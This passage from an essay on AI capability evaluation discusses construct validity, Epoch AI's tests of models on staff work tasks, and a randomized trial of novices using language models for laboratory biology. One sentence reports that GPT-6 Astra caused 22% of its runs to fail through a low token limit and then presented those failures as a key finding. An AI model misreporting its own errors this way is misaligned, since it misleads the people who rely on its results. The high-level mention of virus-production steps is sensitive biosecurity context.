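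The advantage of this approach is that stronger claims require more evidence, so a developer can report the first claim without settling what reasoning is. For claims about constructs, however, Salaudeen and colleagues rely on nomological networks. They acknowledge that AI research still lacks an explicit one, and their framework does not provide it.

GPQA's questions come from experts, who may have favored some subfields over others. If so, a claim about "biology" would be too broad, even though the score is accurate for the topics the test covers. Evaluators can check this by listing the topics in each field and counting the questions on each.

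### Equal index values, unequal work

A direct way to check a claim about usefulness is to give models real work. Epoch AI has tried this with tasks its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each model by the share of requirements its work met, using the requirements a human employee would have to meet. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

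Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also reports similar values for them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 164 and 166. As its title suggests, the models had different strengths, which these similar totals don't show.

In November, Epoch tested the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of the index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

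Tasks like these take a lot of effort to prepare and grade, so there are few of them, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 points. The average also depends on which tasks Epoch includes. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and removing a task that models do well lowers their averages.

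If the gap is real, it is evidence against using the index to choose a model for this kind of work, but not against the index as a summary of benchmark results. Testing whether the index predicts performance at work in general would require comparing many more models than two at the top, since the index might still separate strong models from weak ones very well.

The mistakes suggest that benchmarks leave out parts of a real job. In one experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. On a benchmark, the evaluator would have chosen the token limit. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks built from realistic office tasks and found that even these were relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham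 expect models that improve on such benchmarks to be more useful in practice, but they don't expect a high score to mean that a model can do a whole job.

Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean that a model could take over 65% of the work, because every task in the set would have gone back for revision. A model that meets 82% is clearly better for someone who wants a first draft, but neither model would be good enough for someone who wants to hand over the task completely.

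### Novices with a model's help

Many safety decisions concern what a person could do with a model's help. By mid-2025, leading language models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

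Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 people had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of the tasks were the core steps in making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a kind of virus used in research. Participants received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no protocols. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

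Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With the rates they saw, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

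The other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

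These findings don't contradict the benchmark scores, because the two measure different things. A benchmark gives the model a well-phrased question from an expert and grades the answer. In the laboratory, a beginner has to realize what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry it out by hand. Suppose that at some step a model gives correct advice 90% of the time when someone asks the right question, a beginner asks the right question 60% of the time, and a beginner with correct advice succeeds 30% of the time. If these chances are independent, the beginner gets through the step this way in about 16% of cases. A perfect model would raise that only to 18%. (These numbers are invented.)

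The trial gives some support to this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show hand movements that text can't. Forty percent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. A benchmark score can therefore overstate even the model's own contribution, unless the benchmark includes the kinds of questions beginners ask.

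A developer has to decide which of these capabilities its safety threshold is about. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about help for people with basic training, so a trial with novices bears on it more directly than a biology test does. A claim that a model could replace a rare expert needs different evidence. The trial's result is also only informative for a limited time, because later models may give better advice and people may get better at using them. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that current models could enable.

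### Is prediction enough?

One could object that this concern about constructs is unnecessary. If a maze score predicts how well a warehouse robot will find its way, the robot's buyer doesn't need to know whether the score measures planning, pattern recognition or something without a name. This objection resembles the deflationary view of capability and has defenders in psychology. Salaudeen and colleagues cite Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that psychologists had put too much under the heading of construct validity. In their view, a test is valid for some uses if it leads to good decisions.

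The objection holds when people can observe the outcome often and easily. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints can check a few hundred of the model's decisions every month. If the benchmark score stops predicting the results, the company will find out, and a theory of language understanding would add little.

Prediction is less dependable when the models or the conditions change. In the invented crossed experiment, scores on multiple-choice mazes have a correlation of 0.86 with scores on written mazes in the mixed sample, but only 0.45 among models of similar size. A buyer who relied on the higher figure to choose among similar-sized models would overestimate how well the multiple-choice scores predict the written ones. Splitting the variance explains the drop and would have allowed the buyer to expect it. It also implies that the prediction would get worse if some developers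 trained their models on multiple-choice questions and others didn't.

For some decisions, evaluators have no outcomes to check a measurement against. For example, they cannot check a test of dangerous biological abilities against a record of attacks by people using each model. They have to use substitutes, such as a harmless laboratory task, and the choice of substitute depends on a theory about what the dangerous task requires. Even Epoch's experiment, whose outcomes people could inspect, required deciding which tasks represent the work and what counts as good enough.

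Still, naming a construct doesn't by itself improve predictions. Kearns's model, which separates capability from model size, had only an uncertain advantage in predicting results on new tasks. The ADeLe audit found that no benchmark measured its stated target both widely and exclusively, which suggests that many familiar labels are imprecise. An evaluator who claims that a test measures planning should be able to name a result that the claim predicts and the raw score doesn't, such as success on written mazes by models with no practice in the format.
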